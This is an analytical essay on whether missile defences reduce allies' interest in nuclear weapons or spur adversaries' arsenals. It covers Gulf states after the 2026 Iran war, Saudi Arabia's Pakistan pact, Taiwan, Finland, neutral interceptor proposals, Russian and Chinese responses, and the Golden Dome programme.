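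The United States never turned Clinton's phrase into a defence treaty. After Israel bombed Doha, Qatar's capital, in September 2025, Donald Trump signed an order promising to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States, but Iran attacked Qatar five months later.

### Why the Gulf has no joint system

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman form the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). They have agreed many times to defend themselves together.

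| Date | What the six states agreed |
|---|---|
| 2000 | To treat aggression against one as aggression against all |
| 2013 | To set up a Unified Military Command |
| May 2015 | With Barack Obama at Camp David, to develop a region-wide missile defence, including early warning |
| September 2025 | To share air surveillance and speed up the early-warning system |
| April 2026 | To speed up the early-warning system |
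| November 2026 | To set up a forward command centre in Kuwait |

The ministers who met in September 2025 also promised joint drills between air defence centres within three months (TRT World's *Gulf bloc to strengthen collective security after Israeli attack on Qatar*), but the Iran war began before they had a working warning system. The new joint command centre in Kuwait may not fill the gap either. The GCC's secretary general did not say what forces it would have or when it would open (The National's *GCC defence ministers approve new military command centre in Kuwait*, 2026), and it is unclear whether it will link the six countries' air defences (The Straits Times' *Gulf Arab states close ranks with joint command centre after Iran war*, 2026).

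One obstacle is technical. Mohammed Al Dhaheri of the UAE's diplomatic academy says in Khaleej Times' *Gulf countries need joint missile defence system to respond to attacks* (2026) that the Gulf states want to cooperate, but that their radars and command systems came from different partners and do not work together well.

Politics probably matters more, since governments that trusted each other could have bought compatible equipment at any time since 2000. Dawn's *Gulf states to form ‘regional shield’ against threats* blames rivalries and disagreement about where the threat comes from. From 2017 to 2021 Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain blockaded Qatar, with which they were supposed to be sharing missile warnings. Even during the 2026 war, Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, said Gulf unity was "not at the level required" (The National's *GCC meeting in Jeddah 'first good step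 in right direction'* (2026)).

The main benefit of a joint system for the six Gulf states would be more time to respond. If a neighbour's radar detected a missile earlier, a battery might be able to fire its second interceptor only if the first missed, and so use about 40% fewer interceptors. That would have helped in March 2026, when several of the states were running short. But Iran is so close that even good warning may leave too little time for a second shot. The states also couldn't pool most of their interceptors, because a Patriot in Kuwait can't protect Dubai.

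### Saudi Arabia's nuclear option

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has repeatedly said that he does not want Saudi Arabia to build a nuclear weapon, but that it would if Iran did. He has not offered to drop that condition in return for better defences. Saudi Arabia also seems to have motives other than fear of missiles. War on the Rocks' *Saudi Nuclear Posture After the 12-Day War* (2025) describes a long-standing wish to match the capabilities of Iran and Israel, and links control over nuclear fuel to pride, status and independence.

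For years Saudi Arabia has refused an American demand to give up uranium enrichment. The UAE accepted the same demand in 2009 and got American help with nuclear power. In July 2026 the Trump administration signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that drops the demand. The agreement also does not require the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access, including at short notice.

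The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*, a Reuters report, describes the agreement as allowing Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. But according to an administration memo described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), the agreement creates a legal route for cooperation on nuclear fuel without obliging the United States to supply the technology. The memo also rules out American support for a Saudi weapons programme. Congress can still block the agreement, but it would need a two-thirds majority to override a veto.

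Saudi Arabia is a long way from a bomb and has no operating nuclear power station. Levite's definition of nuclear hedging requires a workable nuclear option, so the kingdom is better described as protecting its freedom to hedge later. It has had Patriots for decades and put its first THAAD battery into service in July 2025, but it did not become any more willing to renounce enrichment as its defences improved.

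### The pact with Pakistan

In September 2025 Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed an agreement to treat an attack on either as an attack on both. They signed it eight days after the Israeli strike on Doha, but Saudi officials denied a connection and said the two countries had been discussing the agreement for years.

Neither government has clearly said whether the pact covers nuclear weapons. Murray Hunter's *Has Saudi Arabia acquired a nuclear option via Pakistan?* quotes remarks suggesting that it might. Asked about nuclear deterrence in a television interview, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that his country's capabilities "will be made available" to Saudi Arabia. A senior Saudi official told Reuters that the pact "encompasses all military means". But NDTV's *Pak Could Be Next Country To Enter Iran-Israel War. Here's Why* notes that Pakistan has never officially announced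 nuclear protection for Saudi Arabia.

There are good reasons to doubt that Pakistan would use its nuclear weapons to protect Saudi Arabia. *Pakistan*, a September 2026 policy brief by Albert Wolf for the Middle East Council on Global Affairs, notes that Pakistan's first-use nuclear doctrine concerns India. Pakistan also has little ability to send large forces abroad and wants to keep working relations with Iran. A Pakistani leader would have to risk Karachi to protect Riyadh, which raises the same doubt Europeans have long had about the American nuclear umbrella. The Washington Institute's *Will Saudi Arabia’s New Defense Agreement with Pakistan Have Proliferation Consequences?* describes the pact as mostly symbolic, partly because Saudi Arabia trades heavily with India, but says it could still affect proliferation in the region.

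During the war Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, reminded Iran of the pact. He later told parliament that the pact had led Iran to strike Saudi Arabia less than its neighbours, according to Indian Defense News' *Nuclear Shadow Over Iran's Gulf Onslaught* (2026). Dar had an interest in saying so. Saudi Arabia had also tried to keep American and Israeli forces from using its territory against Iran, which might explain the difference equally well. The pact did not prevent every attack, since drones hit the Ras Tanura refinery and the American embassy in Riyadh within days of the war's start.

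Saudi Arabia would still be a non-nuclear state if Pakistani warheads protected it. If that protection were credible, it might even make a Saudi bomb less likely, as the American nuclear umbrella has made a Japanese one less likely. The pact therefore shows that Saudi Arabia wanted nuclear deterrence that interceptors had not provided, but not necessarily that it wanted its own nuclear weapons.

### Did the 2026 war raise or lower interest in nuclear protection?

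The American alliance helped to expose the Gulf states to attack. JNS's *The Gulf’s strategic restraint and the Iran war* reports that some of them had asked Trump not to strike Iran. When he did, Iran fired at all six Gulf states. It said it was aiming at American bases, but it also hit airports, hotels and energy plants, and killed at least 16 civilians in the first weeks. *Exclusive-Iran threatens to hit Gulf states if US launches new strikes* (Hafezi and Nakhoul, 2026) cites five sources who said Iran warned in August that it would retaliate against the region's energy infrastructure if America attacked again. Under the decision rule, an ally usually lowers the chance of attack, but this one may have raised it.

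At their April summit, Gulf leaders praised the armed forces for intercepting missiles and drones (Khaleej Times' *GCC leaders say trust with Iran has eroded* (2026)). The National's *Iran war pushes Gulf states towards more assertive defence and deterrence posture* (2026) describes how Gulf states still sought long-term deterrence, and mentions unconfirmed reports that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had secretly bombed Iran. If the reports are true, the two countries turned to conventional retaliation when they found missile defence inadequate, much as Japan turned to counterstrike.

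They also looked for new protectors. Kuwait negotiated a five-year military agreement with Pakistan, offering energy investments in exchange for help with its defence. Wolf writes that Bahrain and Jordan are reportedly exploring something similar. On 7 August Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Turkey signed a joint defence agreement in Mecca (Azhari, Shahid and Gumrukcu, *Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Pakistan pledge mutual defence as Middle East turmoil escalates*, 2026). It replaced the two-country pact. Its stated aim is to "strengthen collective deterrence" (Daud Khattak, *Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Turkey Sign Joint Defense Pact Amid US-Iran Tensions*). None of these agreements openly promises nuclear protection, and the Gulf states may want Pakistani soldiers and Turkish drones at least as much.

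So interest in a nuclear-armed protector seems to have grown, even though the defences worked fairly well. The decision rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a government expects a 1% yearly chance of attack and defences that prevent half the loss. An arsenal that halves the chance of attack is then worth 2.5 units a year, less than its cost of 3. After a war, the government learns that its defences prevent 80% of the loss, but also that the yearly chance of attack is 4%. The arsenal is now worth 4 units a year, so the government wants it even though its defences are better than it had thought.

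The war also showed the Gulf states the limits of nuclear weapons, since Iran fired some 650 medium-range missiles at Israel, which has them. Wolf argues that nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack much better than they deter conventional attack. If so, a Saudi bomb might not have stopped Iran's missiles either. But the United States attacked Iran, which had come close to a bomb without building one, while North Korea, which built one, has not suffered such an attack. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association thinks that several factors, including lost trust in the United States, could push the Gulf states closer to nuclear weapons. In N1's *Hoće li i države Bliskog istoka sad težiti atomskom naoružanju?*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report, she adds that technical and political obstacles make a rapid push for a bomb unlikely.

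The timing makes it hard to blame the 2026 war alone. Wolf traces the loss of confidence in American protection to 2019, when an attack on oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais exposed gaps in Saudi air defence. Saudi Arabia signed its first pact with Pakistan before the war, and had refused to give up enrichment long before the pact.

Iran attacked the UAE more than any other Gulf state, but the UAE is not among the countries that Wolf lists as seeking agreements with Pakistan, and it has not publicly abandoned its 2009 promise not to enrich uranium. Not everyone in the Saudi press wants nuclear protection, either. Khaled Abou Zahr's 2026 Arab News column, *Semipalatinsk nuclear treaty must be extended to include Iran*, calls for extending Central Asia's ban on nuclear weapons to Iran, the Gulf and the wider Middle East. Countries that are heavily attacked while their missile defences are working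 evidently do not all respond in the same way.

### Taiwan

Taiwan has no formal nuclear umbrella, and it gave up its own nuclear weapons programme in 1988 under American pressure. In October 2025 President Lai Ching-te announced the T-Dome, a layered air defence system with better detection and interception. The following month he proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about $40 billion) over eight years, partly to fund the T-Dome.

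Carolyn James's *Preventing Nuclear Use*, an article from the early 2000s, describes Taiwan's 1999 plan to develop a missile defence system similar to the PAC-3. In April 2000 the Clinton administration refused to sell Taiwan destroyers with the Aegis radar and combat system but allowed the sale of a long-range warning radar. Taiwan then said it would build its own defences. China objected because it feared that Taiwan could use the technology to make offensive missiles.

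Taiwan's T-Dome would face far more missiles than any defence has yet stopped. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had about 900 short-range ballistic missiles, as well as longer-range ones. Firing two interceptors at each short-range missile would take 1,800 interceptors, and if 4% of the missiles got through, that would be about 36. China could also use rockets, drones and aircraft, or blockade the island.

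The T-Dome could still be useful against a conventional attack. If it kept runways and command posts working for the first few days, an invasion would be less likely to succeed quickly, and the United States would have more time to decide whether to help. But it can't do everything a bomb might do for Taiwan. China could defeat the island without nuclear weapons, so a Taiwanese bomb would mainly deter invasion by threatening Chinese cities, which missile defences can't do.

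The likely consequences of seeking a bomb explain Taiwan's restraint better than missile defence does. The Pentagon lists Taiwan acquiring nuclear weapons among the events that could lead China to use force. The United States, which supplies most of the island's imported arms, would probably try to stop a new programme as it stopped the earlier one. Taiwan would have strong reasons to remain non-nuclear even without the T-Dome.

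### Northern Europe

Germany launched the European Sky Shield Initiative in October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. More than twenty countries have joined. They buy air defences together, mainly the German IRIS-T against aircraft and cruise missiles, the American Patriot, and the Israeli Arrow 3, which intercepts ballistic missiles above the atmosphere.

Sky Shield is only partly shared. Each government owns and commands the systems it buys, although NATO members can connect theirs through the alliance. The equipment also has gaps. Arrow 3 can't intercept Russia's short-range Iskander missiles because they stay within the atmosphere, so countries must rely on Patriots, which protect only small areas. Germany itself does not treat the initiative as a replacement for nuclear deterrence. It still hosts American nuclear bombs and is buying F-35s to carry them.

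Finland, one of the first countries to join, is a useful test because its other defences are strong. It can mobilise about 280,000 soldiers and has shelter space for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. It has also ordered 64 F-35s and the Israeli David's Sling air defence system. Yet in 2026 it repealed its 1987 ban on bringing nuclear weapons into the country.

The repeal suggests that Finnish leaders do not see strong territorial defence as a reason to keep nuclear weapons out. But it concerns an ally's weapons, and the NPT still bars Finland from acquiring its own. The old law dated from when Finland was neutral, and once the country joined NATO in 2023, its government had reason to remove legal barriers to the alliance's plans, whatever it thought of Finland's defences. The repeal is therefore weaker evidence of unmet demand than Poland's requests to host American weapons.

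### How they compare with Japan

The table compares Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and Finland with Japan after 2006. The ratings are judgements, and Saudi opinion is especially hard to assess because the public has little say over policy.

| Condition | Saudi Arabia | Taiwan | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted patron | Weak: confidence has fallen since 2019 | Weak: arms, but no promise to fight | Mixed: NATO membership, but growing doubt about Washington |
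| Moderate threat | No: repeated attacks in 2026 | No: China claims the island | No: a long border with Russia |
| Domestic aversion to a bomb | Weak: the crown prince has said he would match Iran | Mixed: democratic debate, but a past programme | Strong against a national bomb, weaker against hosting |
| Defences that fit the threat | Mixed: good interception, exposed energy plants | Weak: too many missiles, and a possible blockade | Mixed: strong against invasion, weaker against missiles |

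None of the three comes close to matching Japan. Finland is the nearest match, but it also has a formal nuclear umbrella, so its restraint is weak evidence of what defences could do alone. More interceptors could directly improve only the last condition. They might also increase trust in the patron, but the Gulf states worry that the United States will start wars that others have to endure, and selling them more Patriots does not address that worry.

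### Defences that belong to nobody

James proposed a different arrangement, in which an international force would place interceptors, on land or on ships, at likely flashpoints such as the borders between Iran and Iraq or India and Pakistan. The force would promise to fire at any ballistic missile, whoever launched it. Her main aim was to prevent states that already had a few nuclear weapons from using them, but she added that the force could also protect a non-nuclear state from a nuclear one. This second use is closer to the substitution argument.

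James begins by doubting that small nuclear arsenals deter as reliably as large ones. The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, which gave both a strong reason for caution. A country with two or three simple warheads can't threaten its enemy with complete destruction, so leaders on either side might think they could survive a nuclear war. They might also fear losing their few weapons to a surprise attack and decide to fire first.

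Neutral interceptors would reduce that pressure by making a first strike less likely to succeed and giving leaders more time. Governments that felt safer might keep tighter control over their weapons, which would lower the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. James suggests that the force could also require a protected state, in return, to give up plans to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors indicated an attack.

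The proposal is also meant to avoid an arms race. James expected China to respond to defences owned by Taiwan or Japan by building more missiles. A system that neither controlled might seem less threatening. She suggested placing interceptors meant to stop North Korean missiles in international waters or on Russian soil, and letting China inspect the interceptors.

James does not settle who would command the force. She acknowledges "substantial practical questions" about money, technology and international control, and says she wants only to suggest a direction. But command is the hardest part of the plan, because a missile may arrive within minutes, leaving no time for a council to vote on whether to intercept it. Governments would have to agree on the rules beforehand and trust the officers on duty to follow them, even if the missile came from a country that paid for the system.

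A rule that treats every ballistic missile alike would also favour whichever side relied on other weapons. In 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran mainly from the air, and Iran replied with ballistic missiles. A neutral force following James's rule would have used most of its interceptors on Iran's missiles and done little to stop the bombing, so Iran would have had little reason to accept it. Taiwan poses another difficulty because China regards the island as its territory and could veto any force that needed UN Security Council approval.

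The United States would probably have to supply much of the equipment, and James accepts that it could not keep the technology secret. It now has too few interceptors for its own forces and allies, so it is even less likely to give any to an international command.

Under the plan, a non-nuclear state would depend on a committee instead of a single patron. The force also could not retaliate if a warhead got through. A more modest version would share only warnings of missile launches, but even this has proved difficult. James saw grounds for hope in a 2000 agreement between America and Russia to cooperate on missile defence and other matters. The two countries had also agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging launch warnings, but it never opened.

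## Do defences lead adversaries to build more nuclear weapons?

Defences against a large nuclear power seem to push it towards weapons that can get past them, although they explain only part of what Russia and China have built since 2002. It is harder to judge whether defences discourage countries from building small missile forces. North Korea and Iran, the two countries American planners most wanted to discourage, kept building missiles, but nobody can count the countries that defences may have dissuaded from starting. This matters to a non-nuclear ally because a defence that leads its adversary to build more weapons may leave the ally in greater danger.

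### Dissuasion

Dissuasion is the claim that a hostile state will not acquire missiles if it expects the other side to shoot them down. In 1983 Ronald Reagan made the boldest version of this claim when he called for defences that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The George W. Bush administration had the more modest aim of making a small force of long-range missiles look like a waste of money. Under Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton applied the same reasoning to an Iranian bomb when she spoke of a "defense umbrella".

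Thompson (2009), in *Does Missile Defense Discourage Nuclear Proliferation Part 14*, argued that even a modest defence should discourage proliferation, because if the United States cannot stop a small attack, more countries have reason to acquire missiles that could carry one out. He added that this is true only if the defence works. He had most hope for interceptors that hit a missile during its boost phase, before it releases warheads and decoys, and he urged the new Obama administration to keep three such programmes going.

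Loren Thompson ran the Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank that has taken money from large defence contractors, including Boeing. Boeing led work on the airborne laser, one of the three programmes he recommended. His argument could still be right, but he had a conflict of interest. The laser never entered service, and the Pentagon cancelled another of the three, the Kinetic Energy Interceptor, later in 2009, so nobody has tested his claim with the defences he had in mind.

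The leakage formula implies that defences should be best at dissuading adversaries who can build only a few missiles. Suppose each of the 44 interceptors protecting the American homeland has a 55% chance of hitting its target, roughly the system's test record. If an enemy fired five missiles and the defenders used four interceptors against each, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one warhead getting through. If the enemy fired 20 missiles, the defenders would have only two or three interceptors for each, and three or four warheads would get through on average. An enemy that could build 20 missiles might therefore still find them a fairly good investment, even if the defence made a force of five a poor one.

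In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, proposed a test that separates the two outcomes. A defence should be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that stopping one more missile costs less than building one. An adversary that adds missiles against such a defence falls further behind with each one, whereas it can restore its position against a defence that fails the test by spending less than the defender. Current interceptors usually fail because the several fired at a missile may together cost more than it does. The Cipher Brief's *The Costly Illusion of the Golden Dome* reports that even Michael Guetlein, the general in charge of America's new homeland shield, told Congress in 2026 that using costly interceptors against growing numbers of cheaper weapons was "economically untenable" in the long term.

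### The security dilemma

The opposite claim, that defences lead adversaries to build more nuclear weapons, comes from a much older problem called the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined it as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade, so Germany had reason to fear it even if Britain wanted only to defend itself.

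Weapons that can only defend, such as a line of forts, should avoid the security dilemma because they cannot be used to invade. Jervis thought the dilemma would almost disappear if states could clearly tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. But he also saw that a defence can free its owner to attack elsewhere. In 1936 the German foreign minister reportedly said that once fortifications kept France out of Germany, the countries of Central Europe would have to rethink their foreign policies.

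Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Two states that can each destroy the other's cities in retaliation are both safe from deliberate attack. A state that could protect its own cities would no longer fear retaliation, and could threaten or attack the other. Jervis therefore classed city defences as offensive. Defences around missile silos preserve a state's ability to retaliate without removing the other side's, so some supporters of arms control in the 1970s accepted interceptors around missile fields but opposed them around cities.

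A small calculation shows how a defence can leave its owner worse off. Suppose a country wants at least T warheads to reach an enemy that has struck first. A share s of its arsenal would survive the strike, and the enemy's defences could stop K warheads. The country then needs

N = (T + K) / s

warheads in all. If it wants ten to arrive and a quarter of its arsenal would survive, it needs 40 when the enemy has no defences. If the enemy builds 100 interceptors and can stop 25 warheads, the country needs 140. The enemy has gained nothing, because ten warheads would still reach it after it struck first. And if the country ever fired its whole arsenal without waiting, at least 115 warheads would get through, compared with 40 before.

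Jervis did not think such races were inevitable. A state whose missiles are on submarines that the enemy cannot find has a high s, so it can ignore most of what the other side builds. It can also answer a defence with better weapons instead of more of them. Britain did this in the 1970s, after the Soviet Union put interceptors around Moscow. Britain's secret Chevaline programme fitted its submarine missiles with decoys and hardened warheads, and cut the warheads on each missile from three to two. The United States, partly for the same reason, put several warheads on each of its missiles and ended up with thousands more.

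The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was meant to stop this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to have no more than two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and to ban interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space. Two years later they cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and Russia still runs one there. The United States closed its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976.

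### North Korea and Iran kept building

North Korea is the hardest case for the argument that missile defences dissuade adversaries from building nuclear weapons. The United States built its homeland missile defence system largely because of North Korea, and both that system and the North's nuclear programme grew over the same period.

| Year | American homeland defence | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
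| 2004 | First interceptors in Alaska | Has withdrawn from the NPT |
| 2006 | About a dozen interceptors | First nuclear test |
| 2010 | 30 interceptors | Reveals a uranium enrichment plant |
| 2017 | 44 interceptors | First intercontinental missile tests; sixth nuclear test |
| 2023 | 44 interceptors | First solid-fuel intercontinental missile test |

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads at the start of 2025, so American defences did not persuade it to stop building them. But North Korea's tests also led the United States to order the last 14 interceptors in 2013. American defences and the North Korean threat would therefore have grown together even if the defences had no effect on North Korea.

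North Korea also had reasons to build missiles regardless of American homeland defences. Its shorter-range weapons threaten South Korea and Japan, and, as Powell argued, even a small arsenal may deter an invasion unless American defences are nearly perfect.

Iran's record is more mixed. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its work on weapon design in 2003, before the first interceptor was in place in Alaska. The American invasion of Iraq that year is a more likely cause than missile defence. Iran limited its uranium enrichment under the 2015 nuclear agreement, then raised it to 60%, close to weapons grade, in 2021, three years after Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement. These changes follow diplomacy and pressure much more closely than they follow the number of interceptors.

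Iran built hundreds of missiles that can reach Israel, which has some of the best missile defences in the world, but it has not deployed an intercontinental missile, which would face the weaker American homeland system. This is the opposite of what dissuasion would predict. A supporter of dissuasion could cite the lack of an intercontinental missile and the 2,000-kilometre range limit that Iran's leaders spoke of for years, but that range is enough to reach Israel, and Iran may have chosen the limit to avoid alarming Europe.

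Thompson's claim was about additional countries, so neither of these two is a fair test of it. Both had started their missile programmes in the 1980s or earlier, and a government that has already paid for factories and trained engineers has less reason to stop. If American defences had discouraged other governments from starting, there would be little evidence of it. Libya gave up its nuclear programme and long-range missiles in December 2003, but years of sanctions and the invasion of Iraq are enough to explain that decision. To show that dissuasion works, researchers would need records of a government that decided against buying missiles because it thought American interceptors had made them useless, and no such case is well known.

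### Russia after the ABM Treaty

George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left in June 2002. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never come into force.

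Russia did not respond with more warheads, so the simple prediction that defences produce larger arsenals fails in this case. In May 2002 it had signed another treaty with the United States to reduce deployed strategic warheads. Russia had some 5,000 of these in 2002, and under New START, agreed in 2010, each country accepted a limit of 1,550. SIPRI estimated Russia's total military stockpile, including short-range weapons and warheads in storage, at about 4,300 at the start of 2025, compared with about 3,700 for the United States.

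The response came in the kinds of weapon Russia built. In March 2018 Putin presented a group of new ones and said they answered the American withdrawal from the treaty and the defences that followed. They included:

- Sarmat, a heavy missile that could reach the United States over the South Pole, away from the interceptors in Alaska
- Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres at very high speed inside the atmosphere
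- Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range
- Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to attack coastal cities

A missile defence designed to hit warheads coasting through space cannot stop the last two, and can do little about Avangard. Russia would seem to have little reason to pay for a nuclear torpedo if it were confident that its ordinary missiles would always get through.

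Russia would have built some of these weapons anyway. Sarmat replaces Soviet missiles that were nearing the end of their service lives. Work on gliders like Avangard began in the 1980s, when Soviet engineers sought a response to Reagan's plans. That fits the security dilemma but makes 2002 look less like a turning point. Putin also gave his speech less than three weeks before a presidential election, and weapons that no other country had were good publicity.

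The American system of 2018 did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate either. It could engage about 11 warheads, fewer than one in a hundred of those Russia had deployed. If Russian planners were responding to missile defence, they were responding to what it might become without a treaty to limit it.

### China's build-up

China had more to fear from American defences because its arsenal was much smaller. The first 100 interceptors planned for Alaska would have been enough to engage every long-range missile China had in 2001. Chinese officials warned at the time that a national missile defence would start a new arms race.

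China's arsenal changed little for several years. China then began putting several warheads on some of its older missiles, and in 2021 analysts studying satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in its northern deserts. SIPRI estimates that China had about 240 warheads in 2011 and 600 at the start of 2025. The Pentagon reported in late 2025 that warhead production had slowed, but it still expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China publishes no figures and says it keeps its forces at the lowest level its security requires.

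The formula for N gives a rough estimate of how much of China's buildup the existing American homeland defences can explain. If a quarter of China's arsenal would survive an American attack, China would need 44 more warheads to offset a defence that can stop 11. If only a tenth would survive, it would need 110 more. China has added about 360, so either its planners expect much larger American defences or they are building for other reasons as well.

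Both are probably true. New silos take years to build and stay in use for decades, so in 2021 it was reasonable for China to plan for the defences of the 2030s. The SM-3 Block IIA had passed its test against an intercontinental-range target in 2020, and the United States could put hundreds of those interceptors on ships. But more accurate American weapons also reduce s, the share of China's missiles that would survive a first strike, so China would need more warheads even if the United States had no defences. China is also much richer than it was in 2001, wants armed forces that match its status, and may expect a larger arsenal to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

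The design of some Chinese weapons is better evidence that China is responding to defences than the number of its weapons is. In 2021 China tested a glider that travelled most of the way round the world on a rocket before descending. A weapon like that could approach the United States from the south, where the US has few radars and no interceptors. China would have little reason to build such an expensive weapon if it weren't worried about American defences.

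### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 Trump signed an order for a far more ambitious missile defence system. Earlier presidents had intended the homeland system to stop small attacks, mainly from North Korea, and relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. The order covers missiles of every kind from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", and calls for interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles during their boost phase. It also commits the United States to guaranteeing its ability to retaliate.

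The plan has since narrowed, at least for now. In September 2026 Guetlein said that Golden Dome would prioritise defending against surprise attacks on the country's leaders and attacks by rogue states (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). A first stage, due in 2028, would connect existing radars and interceptors, and a second, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as lasers. But the 2026 National Defense Strategy still refers to defeating "large missile barrages", according to SpaceWar.

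The cost depends on which of these the government builds. Guetlein puts it at $185 billion over ten years. The CBO, Congress's budget office, estimates about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would carry out the original order. Guetlein said such estimates were false because they do not describe what he is building. The CBO's head of national security analysis replied that his office had estimated the cost of the original order, and that the Pentagon had refused to meet with it to discuss anything else. *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (Federal News Network, 2026) covers both sides.

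The CBO says that even the $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Its 7,800 interceptors in orbit could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, because they circle the Earth and most would be in the wrong place at any given moment. This layer accounts for about 70% of the cost of acquiring the system. That is more than $700 billion, or about $70 billion for each missile it could engage at once. The layer fails Nitze's test badly, because an adversary could overwhelm it by launching 20 missiles together instead of ten.

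The narrower plan also has funding problems. Congress provided about $24 billion for missile defence through a special bill in July 2025, but a second such bill now looks unlikely to pass. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that a Republican-led committee warned in November that relying on such bills threatens the programme. The White House has asked for permission to spend $5 billion more under a temporary budget. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They are considering a much smaller defence budget, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defence Budget Faces Democratic Blockade* (2026). The space-based interceptors have passed ground tests and should begin flight tests in 2027.

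Russia and China have responded to Trump's order as written. In a joint statement in May 2026, quoted in Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*, they called the project "an obvious threat to strategic stability" and objected especially to destroying missiles before launch. They also repeated the idea behind the ABM Treaty that limits on offensive and defensive weapons must go together. By then no such limits remained, because New START had expired in February.

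Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention missile defence. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has long refused to negotiate reductions alongside the United States and Russia, which have far larger arsenals.

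It is too early to say whether Golden Dome will lead China or Russia to build more nuclear weapons. The Chinese silos and the weapons Putin presented in 2018 came years before it, so it cannot have caused them, but those programmes are now part of the case for it. Guetlein told a congressional committee in April 2026 that adversaries were building missiles "designed to evade or overwhelm our existing defenses", in testimony cited in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. If some of those missiles were a response to American defences, this is a security dilemma, in which each side treats the other's precautions as a reason to add to its own.

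Under Jervis's distinction, the project might be less alarming if it protected only leaders and command centres, because that would help the United States retaliate without stopping Russia or China from retaliating. But interceptors protecting the president in Washington also protect the city. Russia and China would also have to trust that no later president would expand the system, and the 2025 order gives them little reason to.

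### Regional defences and their radars

The interceptors that allies buy are usually less provocative. A Patriot battery in Japan or Poland cannot intercept an intercontinental missile headed for the United States, so it does not weaken Russia's or China's ability to retaliate. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators agreed that a defence would count as regional, and so escape the ABM Treaty's limits, if neither side tested it against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or further than 3,500 kilometres. An intercontinental warhead arrives at about 7 kilometres a second. The agreement never came into force, and the SM-3 Block IIA has since been tested beyond those limits.

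Regional defences can still change what an adversary builds. In 2019, two years after THAAD arrived in South Korea, North Korea began testing a short-range missile that stays too low for THAAD to intercept for much of its flight. The missile also manoeuvres, pulling up before it reaches its target, which makes it harder for Patriots to hit. North Korea may have wanted such a missile anyway, since Russia has had a similar one for years.

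Radars are harder than interceptors to classify as regional or strategic defences. A THAAD interceptor reaches about 200 kilometres, but the system's radar can track some missiles at well over 1,000 kilometres. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the radar can see a target twice as far away if the target reflects 16 times as strongly. A large rocket climbing from its launch site reflects much more than the small nose of a warhead pointed at the radar, so the radar can track the rocket from farther away.

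China punished South Korea economically for hosting THAAD because it objected to the system's radar. From South Korea, the radar might observe Chinese missiles from the side or behind as they released warheads and decoys, and help the US homeland defence system distinguish between them. That would make every interceptor in Alaska more useful without adding to their number. The United States said it would run the radar in a shorter-range mode meant only to guide THAAD, but crews can change the mode and China has no way to check. It is unclear how much the radar would add, since the United States already had two of the same type in Japan.

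### What a build-up does to the ally

An adversary can undo the effect of defences on an ally's nuclear decision by building more missiles. In the original example of the decision rule, the yearly chance of attack is 1% and an arsenal costs 3 units a year. Defences that prevent half the loss reduce the arsenal's value from 5 units to 2.5, which is below its cost, so the ally does not build it. If the adversary then adds enough missiles that the defences prevent only 35% of the loss, the arsenal is worth 3.25 units and the ally wants it again.

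Even then, the ally has less reason to build a bomb than it had without defences. Defences strengthen that reason overall only if they provoke a larger response. If the new missiles also made the adversary bolder and the chance of attack doubled, the arsenal would be worth 6.5 units, more than at the start. The figures would be the same if the adversary had been going to build those missiles anyway, but the defences would not have caused the buildup.

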